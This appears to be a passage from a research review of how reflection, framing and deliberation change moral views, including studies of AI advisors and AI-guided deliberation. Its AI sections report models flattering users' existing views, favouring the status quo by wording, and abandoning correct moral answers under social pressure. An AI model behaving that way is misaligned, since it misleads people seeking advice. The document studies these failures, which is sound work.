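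Such fluctuation can easily look like moderation. The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66. If an experiment with the same correlation recruited people who scored three points above average on a moral scale, they would score only about two points above average a week later, even if nothing had happened in between. If they had talked with an AI during that week, the experimenter might attribute the one-point drop to the AI. A comparison group that reflects unaided, like the one in a 2026 Google DeepMind experiment, guards against this mistake.

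### Whether expertise removes the effect of order

Carlsmith worried that the order in which people encounter considerations might affect the conclusions they reach. If this happened only to people new to moral philosophy, practice would remove the effect, and an AI might be able to provide that practice.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested professional philosophers on pairs of well-known cases and found that the order of the cases affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. The order also seemed to affect which principles they endorsed. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means of saving others is worse than harming them as a side effect. After reading the cases in one order, 62% of the philosophers endorsed it, compared with 46% after the other order. The order in which someone happens to encounter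 cases could therefore shape the moral theory they form when seeking reflective equilibrium.

For a larger experiment, reported in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Some participants rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar: diverting it so that it kills one person, and pushing a man in front of it. Of those who read about diverting first, 24% gave the two acts the same rating, compared with 45% of those who read about pushing first.

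Most of the difference came from the judgment about diverting. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is extremely bad, diverting was rated 3.2 on average when people read that case first and 4.2 when they read it second (0.62 standard deviations). Ratings of pushing differed by only 0.18. People who had just condemned the push apparently adjusted their view of the diversion to match. The wish to treat similar cases alike, which is supposed to lead people to reflective equilibrium, may therefore make the result depend on which case they judge first.

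Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 of 800 people and another with a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the description gave the number of people who would be saved, and 79% chose it when the description gave the number who would die. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

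Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They typically spent 98 seconds on the first boxcar case, twice as long as the other participants, but the effects of order and wording were not measurably smaller. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems were no less affected, and neither were those who reported a stable opinion beforehand. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two boxcar cases the same was 26% or 56%, depending on the order. Among the remaining philosophers it was 42% or 52%, though the difference between the two groups in the size of the order effect could be due to chance.

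These experiments compare groups, so they give only a minimum for how many people would have answered differently with a different order or wording. That minimum is 21% for the order of the pushing and diverting cases, and 47% of philosophers for the wording of the gamble. The true figures are higher if some people would have changed their answers in the opposite direction.

Some of this wording effect may not be a mistake. Mandel has argued that people may hear "200 people will be saved" as meaning at least 200, which would make the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the wording should have had the same effect every time, yet people's choices were closer to an even split after they had seen a similar problem with the opposite wording. Experts would also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact.

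One of the original findings was not replicated in the larger experiment, where philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect at nearly the same rate in both orders (59% and 62%). So it is well established that order affects philosophers' judgments about these cases, but much less clear that order affects the general principles they accept.

A later test found a limited advantage for expertise. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios designed to produce different framing effects. In one, Carl can make a noise that diverts a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Some participants rated whether he should make a noise that "will result in" the swimmers being saved, and others rated the same choice described as resulting in the fisherman being killed. The wording significantly affected only the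 laypeople, though Wiegmann later said this result would not survive a correction for the number of tests. Across all five scenarios, framing affected both groups, with no significant difference between them. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers may be less biased in some cases, but that nobody can predict which ones without running the experiment.

### Explaining how a policy would work

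Another kind of prompt, asking people to explain how a policy works, seemed for a time to make them more moderate. Rozenblit and Keil showed in 2002 that people think they understand everyday devices such as zips and toilets until they try to explain, step by step, how one works. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In 2013, Fernbach and colleagues reported the same illusion about policies such as a flat tax or a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. People who tried to explain how a policy would produce its effects became less confident that they understood it, and their positions became less extreme. Listing reasons for their position did not have this effect.

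In 2021 Crawford and Ruscio reported three preregistered replications with about a thousand participants in all. People again admitted to understanding less after trying to explain a policy, but they held their positions just as strongly. The original result was appealing because the technique is so easy to use. A person can use it alone, and a non-directive AI could use it by asking "how would that work?"

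The part that survived is still useful, since someone who notices a gap in their knowledge has a reason to fill it. But a person can learn that they don't understand how a flat tax would work and still think it unfair for the same reasons as before.

### Reasoning with people who agree

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory of reasoning, published in 2011, offers one explanation of why thinking alone changes people's views so little. They propose that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others and judge their arguments. If so, people thinking alone should mostly find support for what they already believe, and should accept weak arguments for it because nobody is there to object. They should be much better at finding flaws in other people's arguments. Niemeyer similarly argues in *How Deliberation Happens* that citizens reason poorly alone but can reason well in groups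 if the setting is right.

Mercier and Sperber's best-known evidence is a logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Only about one person in ten solves it alone, but in one experiment about three-quarters of small groups solved it. Anyone who finds the answer can show the rest of the group that it is correct. Moral questions rarely have answers that can be demonstrated this way, so it is less certain that groups would show the same improvement on them.

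The theory also predicts trouble for a group whose members already agree, because they will give each other arguments for one side and nobody will check them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has written extensively about group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to move further in the direction they already leaned after talking with each other. They hear more arguments for the popular side, and they also want the group to think well of them.

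Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested how discussion among like-minded people changes their views. They recruited about 60 people from two Colorado cities, Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, and put them into small groups with others from their own city. The groups discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, people from Boulder were more liberal than before and people from Colorado Springs were more conservative, even in their private answers. Members of each group disagreed less with one another, but participants from the two cities had moved further apart.

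Ordinary conversation does not always have this effect. In *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021) describe an experiment that randomly assigned 2,793 people at 19 American town hall meetings to tables of about eight. Arguments appeared to explain the changes in people's opinions better than ideological polarization did. They also cite research in which groups with a facilitator avoided the polarization that can occur without one.

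### Mixed groups with shared information

The political scientist James Fishkin designed deliberative polling to avoid like-minded groups. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefing material. Participants then discuss the issue in small groups with a moderator, question experts and answer the survey again. They don't have to reach a joint decision, which reduces the pressure to conform.

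In 2000, a Danish deliberative poll considered whether the country should adopt the euro. According to Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions*, support rose from 45% to 56%, and opposition also rose, from 37% to 43%. The share who supported neither side must therefore have fallen from 18% to 1%, while supporters' lead grew from 8 points to 13. Deliberation helped participants make up their minds, but it didn't bring the two sides together. Participants learned more about the arguments on both sides and still knew more three months later. At least a fifth changed their minds more than once during the process.

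In a larger poll in 2019, Fishkin and colleagues gathered more than 500 registered American voters for a long weekend to discuss five national issues. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals, compared with a control group that did not attend. The result may differ from Denmark's partly because people have to pick a side in a referendum, but can shift by degrees in a survey about many policies.

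Citizens' juries usually do produce a joint verdict, and because they are smaller, researchers can follow each member more closely. In 2000, twelve jurors spent four days considering the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through a World Heritage area in Australia's far northeast. They ranked five options, from paving the road to closing it. *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) reports every juror's ranking. The number who put closure first rose from two to seven, and the number who put it last fell from seven to zero. The average correlation between two jurors' rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, rose from about 0.15 to 0.73.

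The jurors achieved this without giving up their basic values. They cared about the environment and fair access for local communities both before and after, and better information largely resolved their disagreement. They stopped believing that erosion from the road was permanently damaging coral reefs and that the road provided an important quick route to remote areas, two claims that campaigners on opposing sides had been using to stir up emotion. They also became more worried that the road would bring development to the rainforest, and they learned of another route that could serve the communities.

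Goodin and Niemeyer, in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, found that jurors changed their views more while hearing evidence than during the formal discussion. They attribute much of this to "deliberation within", in which people privately imagine other points of view and weigh them. The evidence came first and took three times as long as the discussion, which could explain part of the difference. But Thompson and colleagues report that when Canadian citizens' assemblies discussed the issue both before and after receiving information, the information still had the most influence.

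Reading the same information at home might not have had the same effect. The jurors questioned witnesses and talked informally while hearing the evidence, and they knew they would soon have to justify their views to the others. In an Irish experiment that Thompson and colleagues describe, people who received the same information packs but did not meet to discuss them changed their opinions less than those who met. Someone who consults an AI in private can easily get the information, but may have no reason to prepare to defend their conclusions to people who disagree.

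Even a well-run process can lead similar groups to different places. Thompson and colleagues ran three juries on wind farms in Scotland, with 47 members in all and the same format and facilitators. They measured support for wind power on a scale from −12 to 12:

| Jury | Wind farm nearby | Start | After the evidence | After a break of two or three weeks | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aberfeldy | Operating | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
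| Coldstream | None | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Helensburgh | Proposed | 0.4 | −6.6 | −6.4 | −8.2 |

The difference between the most and least favourable juries grew from 3.9 points to 10.5. In Helensburgh, members ended up closer to one another and much more hostile to wind power. They had started out divided and had heard from witnesses on both sides, so the shift did not come from like-minded people encouraging each other. The prospect of a wind farm two kilometres away may have changed which evidence they found important. That jury had only 14 people, so individual personalities could also have made a large difference.

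### Days of reflection and the long reflection

In these studies, the clearest agreement came when people who disagreed received the same information and had to answer each other's arguments, although this didn't bring everyone together in Denmark or Helensburgh. Views most clearly became more extreme when people talked mainly to others who already shared them. The views of people left to themselves mostly fluctuated, with no clear tendency towards agreement or extremity.

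The juries met for a few days, and the studies of repeated judgments lasted about two weeks. Toby Ord and Will MacAskill have proposed a much longer process, the "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and then spend perhaps centuries or longer working out what to value.

Slow movement towards or away from agreement could easily go undetected over such a period. If a week of reflection moved everyone 1% of the way towards a shared answer, someone three points away would move by 0.03 points. With as much fluctuation as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found, a study would need more than 20,000 participants to detect this reliably. Keswani and colleagues did find that the weights they estimated for a person matched less well the further apart the sessions were, which suggests that some changes accumulate, but the relationship was weak.

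Professional philosophers come closest to showing what longer reflection does, since some of them have thought about the trolley problem for decades. Schwitzgebel and Cushman find it hard to believe that the order of the cases would change the verdict of someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who helped make the problem famous. They may be right about her, but they looked for a level of expertise at which order stops affecting philosophers' judgments and did not find one.

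## How far an AI advisor's moral answers depend on framing

An AI advisor could help people notice when wording or order is swaying their moral judgments, but only if its answers were steadier than theirs. A good advisor's answer should change when a morally important fact changes, but not when only the description changes. Tests of language models have found both kinds of failure.

### Existing plans and new ones

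In one test, a chatbot advised a hypothetical political staffer against making wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. When the pause was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

This pair comes from *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026), by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes the design. The researchers built 24 scenarios by combining four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three roles for the user and two phrasings. They ran each scenario with every whole-number trade-off from 1% to 100%, once with the plan as a new proposal and once as an existing policy. That made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. Another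 AI model classified the 28,800 replies as going ahead, backing out or unclear, and one researcher checked a sample by hand.

The chatbots supported a plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. Each existing plan was paired with a new one that had the same trade-off, so describing the plan as existing or new must have changed the answer in at least 36% of pairs. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

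Some preference for existing policy is reasonable, because repealing a rule takes effort and a rule that has survived may have advantages that the prompt doesn't mention. These reasons could justify a modest preference, but probably not twice as many recommendations.

The bias was clearest in the policy trade-offs, which also raise the most obviously moral questions. The researchers found no strong sign of it in recipes, 40% of which were vegetarian or vegan, or in advice on home heating, where 21% of recommendations were for heat pumps. The chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to someone whose old car was electric, but the researchers call this result tentative, and a driver who already has a charger at home has a practical reason to buy electric again. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), the chatbots recommended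 electric cars more often to users in Norway than in Canada, but in both countries less often than people were already buying them.

A tendency to answer "no" could explain part of it. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A typical model answers "no" both when the person asks whether to leave the call and help and when they ask whether to stay on the call instead of helping. PsyPost reports that people don't have this bias, though they do have a weaker form of the models' preference for inaction. The staffer with the turbines was also told "no" twice, first about the pause and then about its repeal. Asking "should we keep the pause?" would help separate the explanations, because a model that favours existing policy would say yes.

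### Ordinary rewording

Rewording a dilemma without changing which option is already in place seems to affect answers less. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen-3.7-Max, on dilemmas with a seven-point answer scale. When they reworded a sample of the dilemmas twice, the top answer stayed the same across all three wordings in 50% to 75% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Each model's ranking of the dilemmas hardly changed, so many of the differences were probably small, such as a move from 5 to 6. *Moral Safety in LLMs* tested a different change in 2026 and found even steadier results. Adding a description of the consequences left a model's decision the same in 73% to 97% of dilemmas.

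*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites work on political questionnaires in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in results, and phrasing under 2%. But such figures compare models over many questions, whereas a person seeking advice often asks one question once. One model can be reliably to the left of another and still give different answers, depending on phrasing, about whether a user should forgive their brother. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) also finds that the same model sometimes gives different verdicts on the same scenario in different languages.

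### Small changes that ought to matter

An advisor could pass all these tests by ignoring what the user wrote. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few letters or words in each of 30 moral scenarios from earlier research to greatly alter its meaning. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four models.

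| Change | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* → *shave* him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* → *rats* | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |
| Leaving children alone in a car on a hot day for two *hours* → *seconds* | −3.4 → −1.9 | −3.9 → −3.7 |

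The changes to the scenarios moved people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1.18 for Llama-3.1 70B, and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of Llama trained on the results of psychology experiments. On the original scenarios, the models' ratings matched people's almost perfectly, so a researcher who had tested only those familiar cases would have concluded that the models judged much as people do.

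Some of the altered scenarios are bizarre (one involves an elderly mosquito and a lift), and much stronger models have since replaced all four. The results still point to a risk for anyone whose situation differs from a common one in only one detail. For example, someone who is hiding money from a husband who gambles it away might get a standard answer about honesty in marriage that doesn't account for the gambling.

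### Several moral theories in one answer

A model's reasons can also change as it works towards an answer. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B judge 1,200 scenarios in four steps. The models had to identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives, and then reach a judgment.

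For each step, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, divided 100 points among five ethical theories:

- Kantian deontology, which appeals to duties
- act utilitarianism, which appeals to total welfare
- virtue ethics, which appeals to good character
- contractualism, which appeals to principles nobody could reasonably reject
- contractarianism, which appeals to rules that self-interested people would agree to

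The theory with the most points became the step's framework. For example, a model considering whether a doctor should break a patient's confidence might start with the duty to keep secrets and finish by weighing harms, which would count as at least one switch between frameworks.

Depending on the model, 55.4% to 57.7% of consecutive steps switched moral framework, and 16.4% to 17.8% of answers kept the same one throughout. This is less switching than chance would produce. If the frameworks were random, 80% of steps would switch and fewer than 1% of answers would keep one framework.

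Many of the switches were also narrow. The leading theory received 36 points on average, and more than 50 in only 8.1% of steps. If one step gave duty 36 points and welfare 34, and the next reversed these numbers, the method would record a switch although the reasoning had barely changed. The instructions also encouraged switching by giving each step a different task. All three models turned to utilitarianism at the third step, where they had to consider multiple perspectives.

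Switching between moral theories may reflect balanced consideration. A thoughtful friend would also ask the doctor about the promise, the danger to other people and what a good doctor would do. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, step-by-step answers matched the expected judgment 60.8% of the time when the models could mix theories, and 53.4% when they had to use one. The second figure is an average over all five theories, including any that suited the scenario badly, so a well-chosen single theory might have done better. Human checkers rated 94.4% of the switches they saw as logically justified. GPT-OSS-120B's scores imply that it rated hardly any as justified, which is a good reason not to rely on an automated judge of coherence.

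Huang and colleagues also tried to change Llama's and Qwen's judgments. They chose 20 answers that had kept one framework and 20 that had switched, and challenged each with an appeal to consequences, an appeal to authority and an emotional appeal. The models changed or modified their judgment in 88.3% of the challenges to switching answers and 68.3% of the challenges to consistent ones. Appeals to authority nearly always worked on both, so nearly all of the difference came from the other two kinds of challenge. Appeals to consequences succeeded 80% of the time against switching answers and 40% against consistent ones, and emotional appeals succeeded 85% and 70% of the time.

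With only 40 answers, this is weak evidence that switching makes a model easier to persuade. Harder dilemmas might cause both the switching and the openness to persuasion, since they involve more considerations and offer less reason to keep an answer. Even the consistent answers usually changed under persuasion, which is more worrying for a user.

### When the user already has a view

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared the judgments that seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made of people's posts independently with those they gave when replying to the user. All seven models' judgments differed significantly between the two settings. When the judgments differed, the reply either fully endorsed the user's opinion or avoided taking a position. A user may therefore get a kinder judgment than the same model would give to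 a bystander.

Models don't adopt every view they are shown, and they close a smaller share of the gap when the view is further from their own. In Wang and Koch's main experiment, each model saw its earlier answer and then an argument for a different position. The models closed 30% to 50% of the gap when the position was one or two points away, but only 7% to 24% when it was at least four points away. In 157 trials at these longer distances, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never moved to the exact position being argued for.

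Closing 40% of a two-point gap and closing 20% of a four-point gap both move the answer by 0.8 points, so the smaller percentage need not reflect principled resistance. Extreme users fail to win the model's full agreement partly because they ask for a larger change. Someone who mildly disagrees is more likely to win it, and may then mistake that agreement for independent support.

Sensitivity to framing matters more because models yield to bad advice as well as good. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models, including GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, the models corrected 40% of their wrong answers under this pressure and abandoned 32% of their right ones. On moral questions, both figures were 37%.

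Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models can't distinguish helpful moral pressure from harmful pressure. Their test can't quite show this, because the models matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time before any pressure, which is about chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to the answer key, pressure towards the key and pressure away from it will have similar effects. GPT-4o scored 48.6% here but 76% on some questions from the same benchmark in Huang and colleagues' pilot, so the format may explain the low score. The size of the effect is still informative, since misleading pressure reversed 13% of GPT-4o's matching moral answers and 68% of GPT-4o-mini's even though it contained no argument.

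### Asking another company's model

A second model's opinion helps most on questions where models disagree. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five frontier models on 100 scenarios. All five reached the same verdict on 79 but disagreed on the other 21, including some that people also dispute, such as pushing someone off a footbridge, torturing someone to find a ticking bomb, and editing the genes of embryos. Letting the models reason for longer reduced disagreement on the disputed scenarios but created it on a few of the easy ones.

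Models differ in how they judge everyday quarrels. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), GPT initially decided that the person was not in the wrong in 79% to 85% of dilemmas, compared with about 55% for Claude and about 51% for Gemini. Someone who asks whether they behaved badly could therefore get a different answer depending on which model they use.

A second model that confirms the verdict may add few new reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that frontier models selected moral grounds more like one another's than like people's. The gap between models and people was widest for duties. On average, a person and a model shared fewer than a quarter of the duty-based principles that either picked for a case.

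### One decision, two descriptions

Imagine that Ana and Beth's father has spent a month in a care home after a fall, and his booking ends on Friday. The sisters have the same values, caring most about his safety and then about his independence. Ana thinks of his flat as where he lives, so she asks a chatbot whether they should move him into care. Beth thinks of the care home as his present arrangement, so she asks whether they should take him out. Both sisters are describing his situation accurately.

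A chatbot that favours existing arrangements, or tends to say "no", will advise Ana against starting care and Beth against ending it. At the rates in the policy study, the chatbot would support care for Beth but not for Ana in at least 36% of such cases. The rate for family decisions could be quite different, as it was for recipes and heating.

The chatbot will also give reasons. Ana may read about the value of independence and Beth about the danger of another fall, and each may adjust her priorities to fit. They would then have different values, despite starting with the same ones, because they phrased a question differently. If Ana mentions that she would rather have him at home, their values may differ even more.

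The sisters could discover the problem by swapping questions. They could also describe the flat and the care home without calling either one the current arrangement, or follow Wynes's suggestion and ask the chatbot to argue for doing something new. Trying another company's chatbot would help less, because the six in the policy study leaned the same way.

Even if every wording produced the same advice, they would still need to check that the advice depended on their father's situation. They could change a fact that ought to matter, such as whether he has fallen once this year or six times. If the advice stayed the same, they should ask why the extra falls made no difference.

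## Experiments in which AI guides reflection without taking a side

Ana and Beth received opposite advice because they described the same situation differently. An AI that only asks questions can't give opposite advice, but its choice of questions might also affect what people conclude.

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues at Google DeepMind and MIT (2026) tested an AI that guides reflection without taking a side. Their 1,173 American participants formed 391 groups of three.

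### Seven minutes of questions

Each participant read a short, neutral briefing about one of three policies and rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. The first would make people work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The second would let police use live facial recognition in public places, and the third would end federal funding for public broadcasters.

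Participants then spent seven minutes on one of three randomly assigned tasks: chatting with an AI, writing answers to questions about their view, or watching an unrelated video. They rated the policy again, then discussed it by text for ten minutes with two people who had done the same task. No AI took part in the discussion. Participants then rated the policy a third time.

The AI was Gemma 4, an open model from Google. It was instructed to help people state their view and main reason, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might think. It was told not to praise or criticise a position, argue for either side, or try to make anyone less extreme. It could raise only one opposing consideration, whereas the CONSIDER prototype presents a whole opposing opinion. The written exercise asked the same questions, so comparing it with the AI shows the effect of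 getting a reply.

One participant mildly favoured the Medicaid rule, on the principle that people who receive help should contribute to society. The AI asked how the rule would work in practice, and the participant couldn't say. When the participant later remarked that health is the main source of wealth, the AI asked how the principle fitted with people needing to be healthy to work. The participant found the question "somewhat circular" and told the group that the rule might unfairly hurt people with health problems. Their rating fell from 5 to 4.

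The AI never called the rule unfair, but its question contained an argument against the rule. It could instead have asked whether the exemptions for people with disabilities, which the briefing described, would solve the problem. So a non-directive AI can still influence people by choosing which considerations to raise, much as a truthful chatbot can by choosing which facts to mention.

### Whether the discussions were better

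Li and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether reflection improved the discussions that followed. They scored messages with the Discourse Quality Index, which gives points for justifying a position, appealing to the common good, respecting other people and their arguments, and looking for compromise. Groups that had reflected with the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, which puts about 62% of the AI groups above the median video group. The AI groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those that had written, and writing alone made no detectable difference.

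The advantage over writing is the less certain of the two. It fell to 0.23 and narrowly missed statistical significance when the researchers gave equal weight to each member of a group instead of each message.

Gemma also did the scoring. It wasn't told how participants had prepared, but it might give higher scores to arguments organised the way it would organise them, and it had just spent seven minutes helping one set of participants organise theirs. A second Google model, Gemini, gave the groups similar scores, with a correlation of 0.88. People checked a sample of 108 messages. On the 89 that both they and Gemma considered relevant, their total scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.70. Agreement was good on how well a message justified its position (0.74) but almost absent on respect for the groups that a policy affects (0.05). The sample had only 36 messages from each kind of preparation,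 too few to show whether Gemma's scores were biased towards the people it had helped.

The AI probably helped people give better reasons, at least for the next ten minutes. The index doesn't measure whether their conclusions were right, so a careful, courteous argument for a cruel policy could score well.

The benefit appeared in the 303 groups that began with people on both sides (0.38) but not in the 88 one-sided groups (0.04). There were so few one-sided groups, though, that the true effect in them could be about as large as in the mixed groups.

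### Earlier changes of mind

More people changed their rating while reflecting with the AI than while writing or watching the video, but by the end, ratings in all three groups had changed by about the same amount.

| | AI | Writing | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating during the seven minutes | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
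| Average movement during the seven minutes | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average movement from start to finish | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

About 13 more people in every 100 changed their rating with the AI than after an unrelated video (17.4%).

Li and colleagues suggest that the AI led people to have part of the discussion in their heads, so some of their change in opinion came before they met the group. The equal totals fit this explanation. Average opinions also moved in a similar way however people had prepared. People became about a third of a point more opposed to facial recognition and the Medicaid rule, and hardly moved on broadcasting. This makes it unlikely that the AI pushed everyone towards one side, but it could still have moved different people in different directions, depending on what it asked them.

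The figures also allow a rough check of whether the early changes lasted. Someone who goes from 5 to 4 and back to 5 has moved one point in each stage but none overall, so each point reversed makes the sum of the two stages two points larger than the total. People who used the AI moved 0.42 points while reflecting and 0.55 in the discussion, but only 0.73 overall, which implies that the discussion reversed about 0.12 of the first 0.42 points, or 29%. The same calculation gives 31% for the video, where the early movement was presumably mostly noise. There is therefore little sign that changes made with the AI lasted any longer than those made after the video. But ten minutes is a short test, and a good argument from another person is a legitimate reason to change back.

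Writing alone left people's positions slightly more extreme than the video did, by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Some theories predict this because they hold that people thinking alone mostly rehearse what they already believe, but the evidence for the effect here is weak. Li and colleagues made 18 comparisons at this stage without correcting for their number, and about one would look this strong by chance. People who used the AI fell in between and did not differ significantly from either of the other groups, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI prevents the effect. The effect had disappeared by the end of the discussion.

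The writers also reported understanding the policy less well, mainly because more of them admitted to gaps in their knowledge (41.7%, compared with 21.5% of those who used the AI). They were humbler about their knowledge but not more moderate. Crawford and Ruscio found the same pattern when they asked people to explain how policies work.

The AI's clearest advantage over writing was that, before the discussion, its users reported more empathy with the other side and a better understanding of its reasons, both by about 0.15 standard deviations. One AI user told the group that facial recognition could help to catch criminals and find missing people. Ratings alone would not have shown this, because the user opposed the technology as strongly as possible all three times.

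### Whether the AI groups converged more

The two most opposed members of each group usually moved closer together during the discussion. The distance between them shrank by 0.56 points on average after reflection with the AI, 0.45 after writing and 0.37 after the video. Li and colleagues say that AI reflection may therefore prepare people to build deeper consensus.

The researchers found in separate tests that each kind of group had narrowed, but they report no test of whether one kind narrowed more than another. Their figures allow a rough test. The p-value for the video groups, 0.008, implies a standard error of about 0.14 points. If the AI groups had a similar standard error, the difference between the two has a standard error of about 0.20 points. The difference is 0.19 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

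The measurement also starts after the reflection, and the researchers do not report how much the groups narrowed from their first ratings. Suppose the outermost members of two groups begin 4 points apart. One group watches the video, narrows by 0.37 in the discussion, and finishes 3.63 apart. In the other group, the AI's questions first widen the gap to 4.19, and the discussion then narrows it by 0.56, also to 3.63. The AI group narrows more in the discussion only because the reflection had moved its members further apart.

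Another result suggests that the groups ended with about the same amount of disagreement among their members. The final average distance from the neutral midpoint differed by only 0.01 points between people who had used the AI and those who had watched the video. In a group with members on both sides, that distance largely determines how far apart they are. The experiment is good evidence that a short discussion brings people who disagree a little closer, but not that AI-guided reflection brings them closer still.

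Groups without opponents became more extreme, as the like-minded groups in Colorado did. Their average distance from the midpoint rose from 2.08 to 2.39 during the discussion, while in mixed groups it barely changed. The increase was smallest after AI reflection, in which participants imagined an opponent for seven minutes (0.24, compared with 0.36 after the video), but this difference could also be due to chance.

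Even a clear result would have been about opinions on three policies, not values. Someone who turns against the Medicaid rule may still think everyone should contribute, and have realised only that the paperwork would catch people who are ill. The session took about half an hour, and nobody asked participants a month later what they thought.

### The Habermas Machine

An earlier Google DeepMind system, described by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, gave people a statement to agree on. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. They tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

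Members of a group never talked to one another. The procedure was:

1. Each member privately wrote a paragraph giving their opinion.
2. One language model drafted 16 possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule then picked the winner of this simulated election.
3. The system repeated this to produce several statements. Members ranked them and privately criticised the one that came top.
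4. The system used the criticisms to write revised statements, and members ranked those too.

Such a system can be neutral about the voting age, but its designers still have to decide how much a minority's objections should count. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, attribute most of the statements' popularity to the simulated election. They also describe an earlier version with several ways of combining preferences, from weighting everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied member. Carlsmith raised the same problem about a parliament of one's possible selves.

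In 75 of the groups, one participant acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. The machine's statements were longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly when Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. Members also preferred the revised statements to the first ones 64% to 68% of the time.

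People's own opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured this by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a four-to-one split scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. Scores rose by about 8 points on average. In the first set of groups, the share with unanimous opinions rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

This measure depends only on how many members are on each side, not on how far apart their views are. If four members of a group are at 5 on a seven-point scale and the fifth moves from 3 to 5, the score rises from 60 to 100. If four members move from 7 to 5 while the fifth moves from 1 to 3, the score stays at 60, although the two sides are now much closer.

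In a comparison group, people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change. Here the researchers did test the difference between the two conditions, and it was statistically significant. But the comparison group couldn't criticise anything or talk, so the result doesn't show that the AI mediator is better than conversation. The AI may not have been essential either, because opinions converged by a similar amount in the rounds where members preferred the human mediator's statement. The benefit may come from any mediator who consults people privately and then proposes something acceptable.

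Tessler and colleagues also ran a small online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Every group considered the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion shifted in a consistent direction. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but opinion on Brexit did not change.

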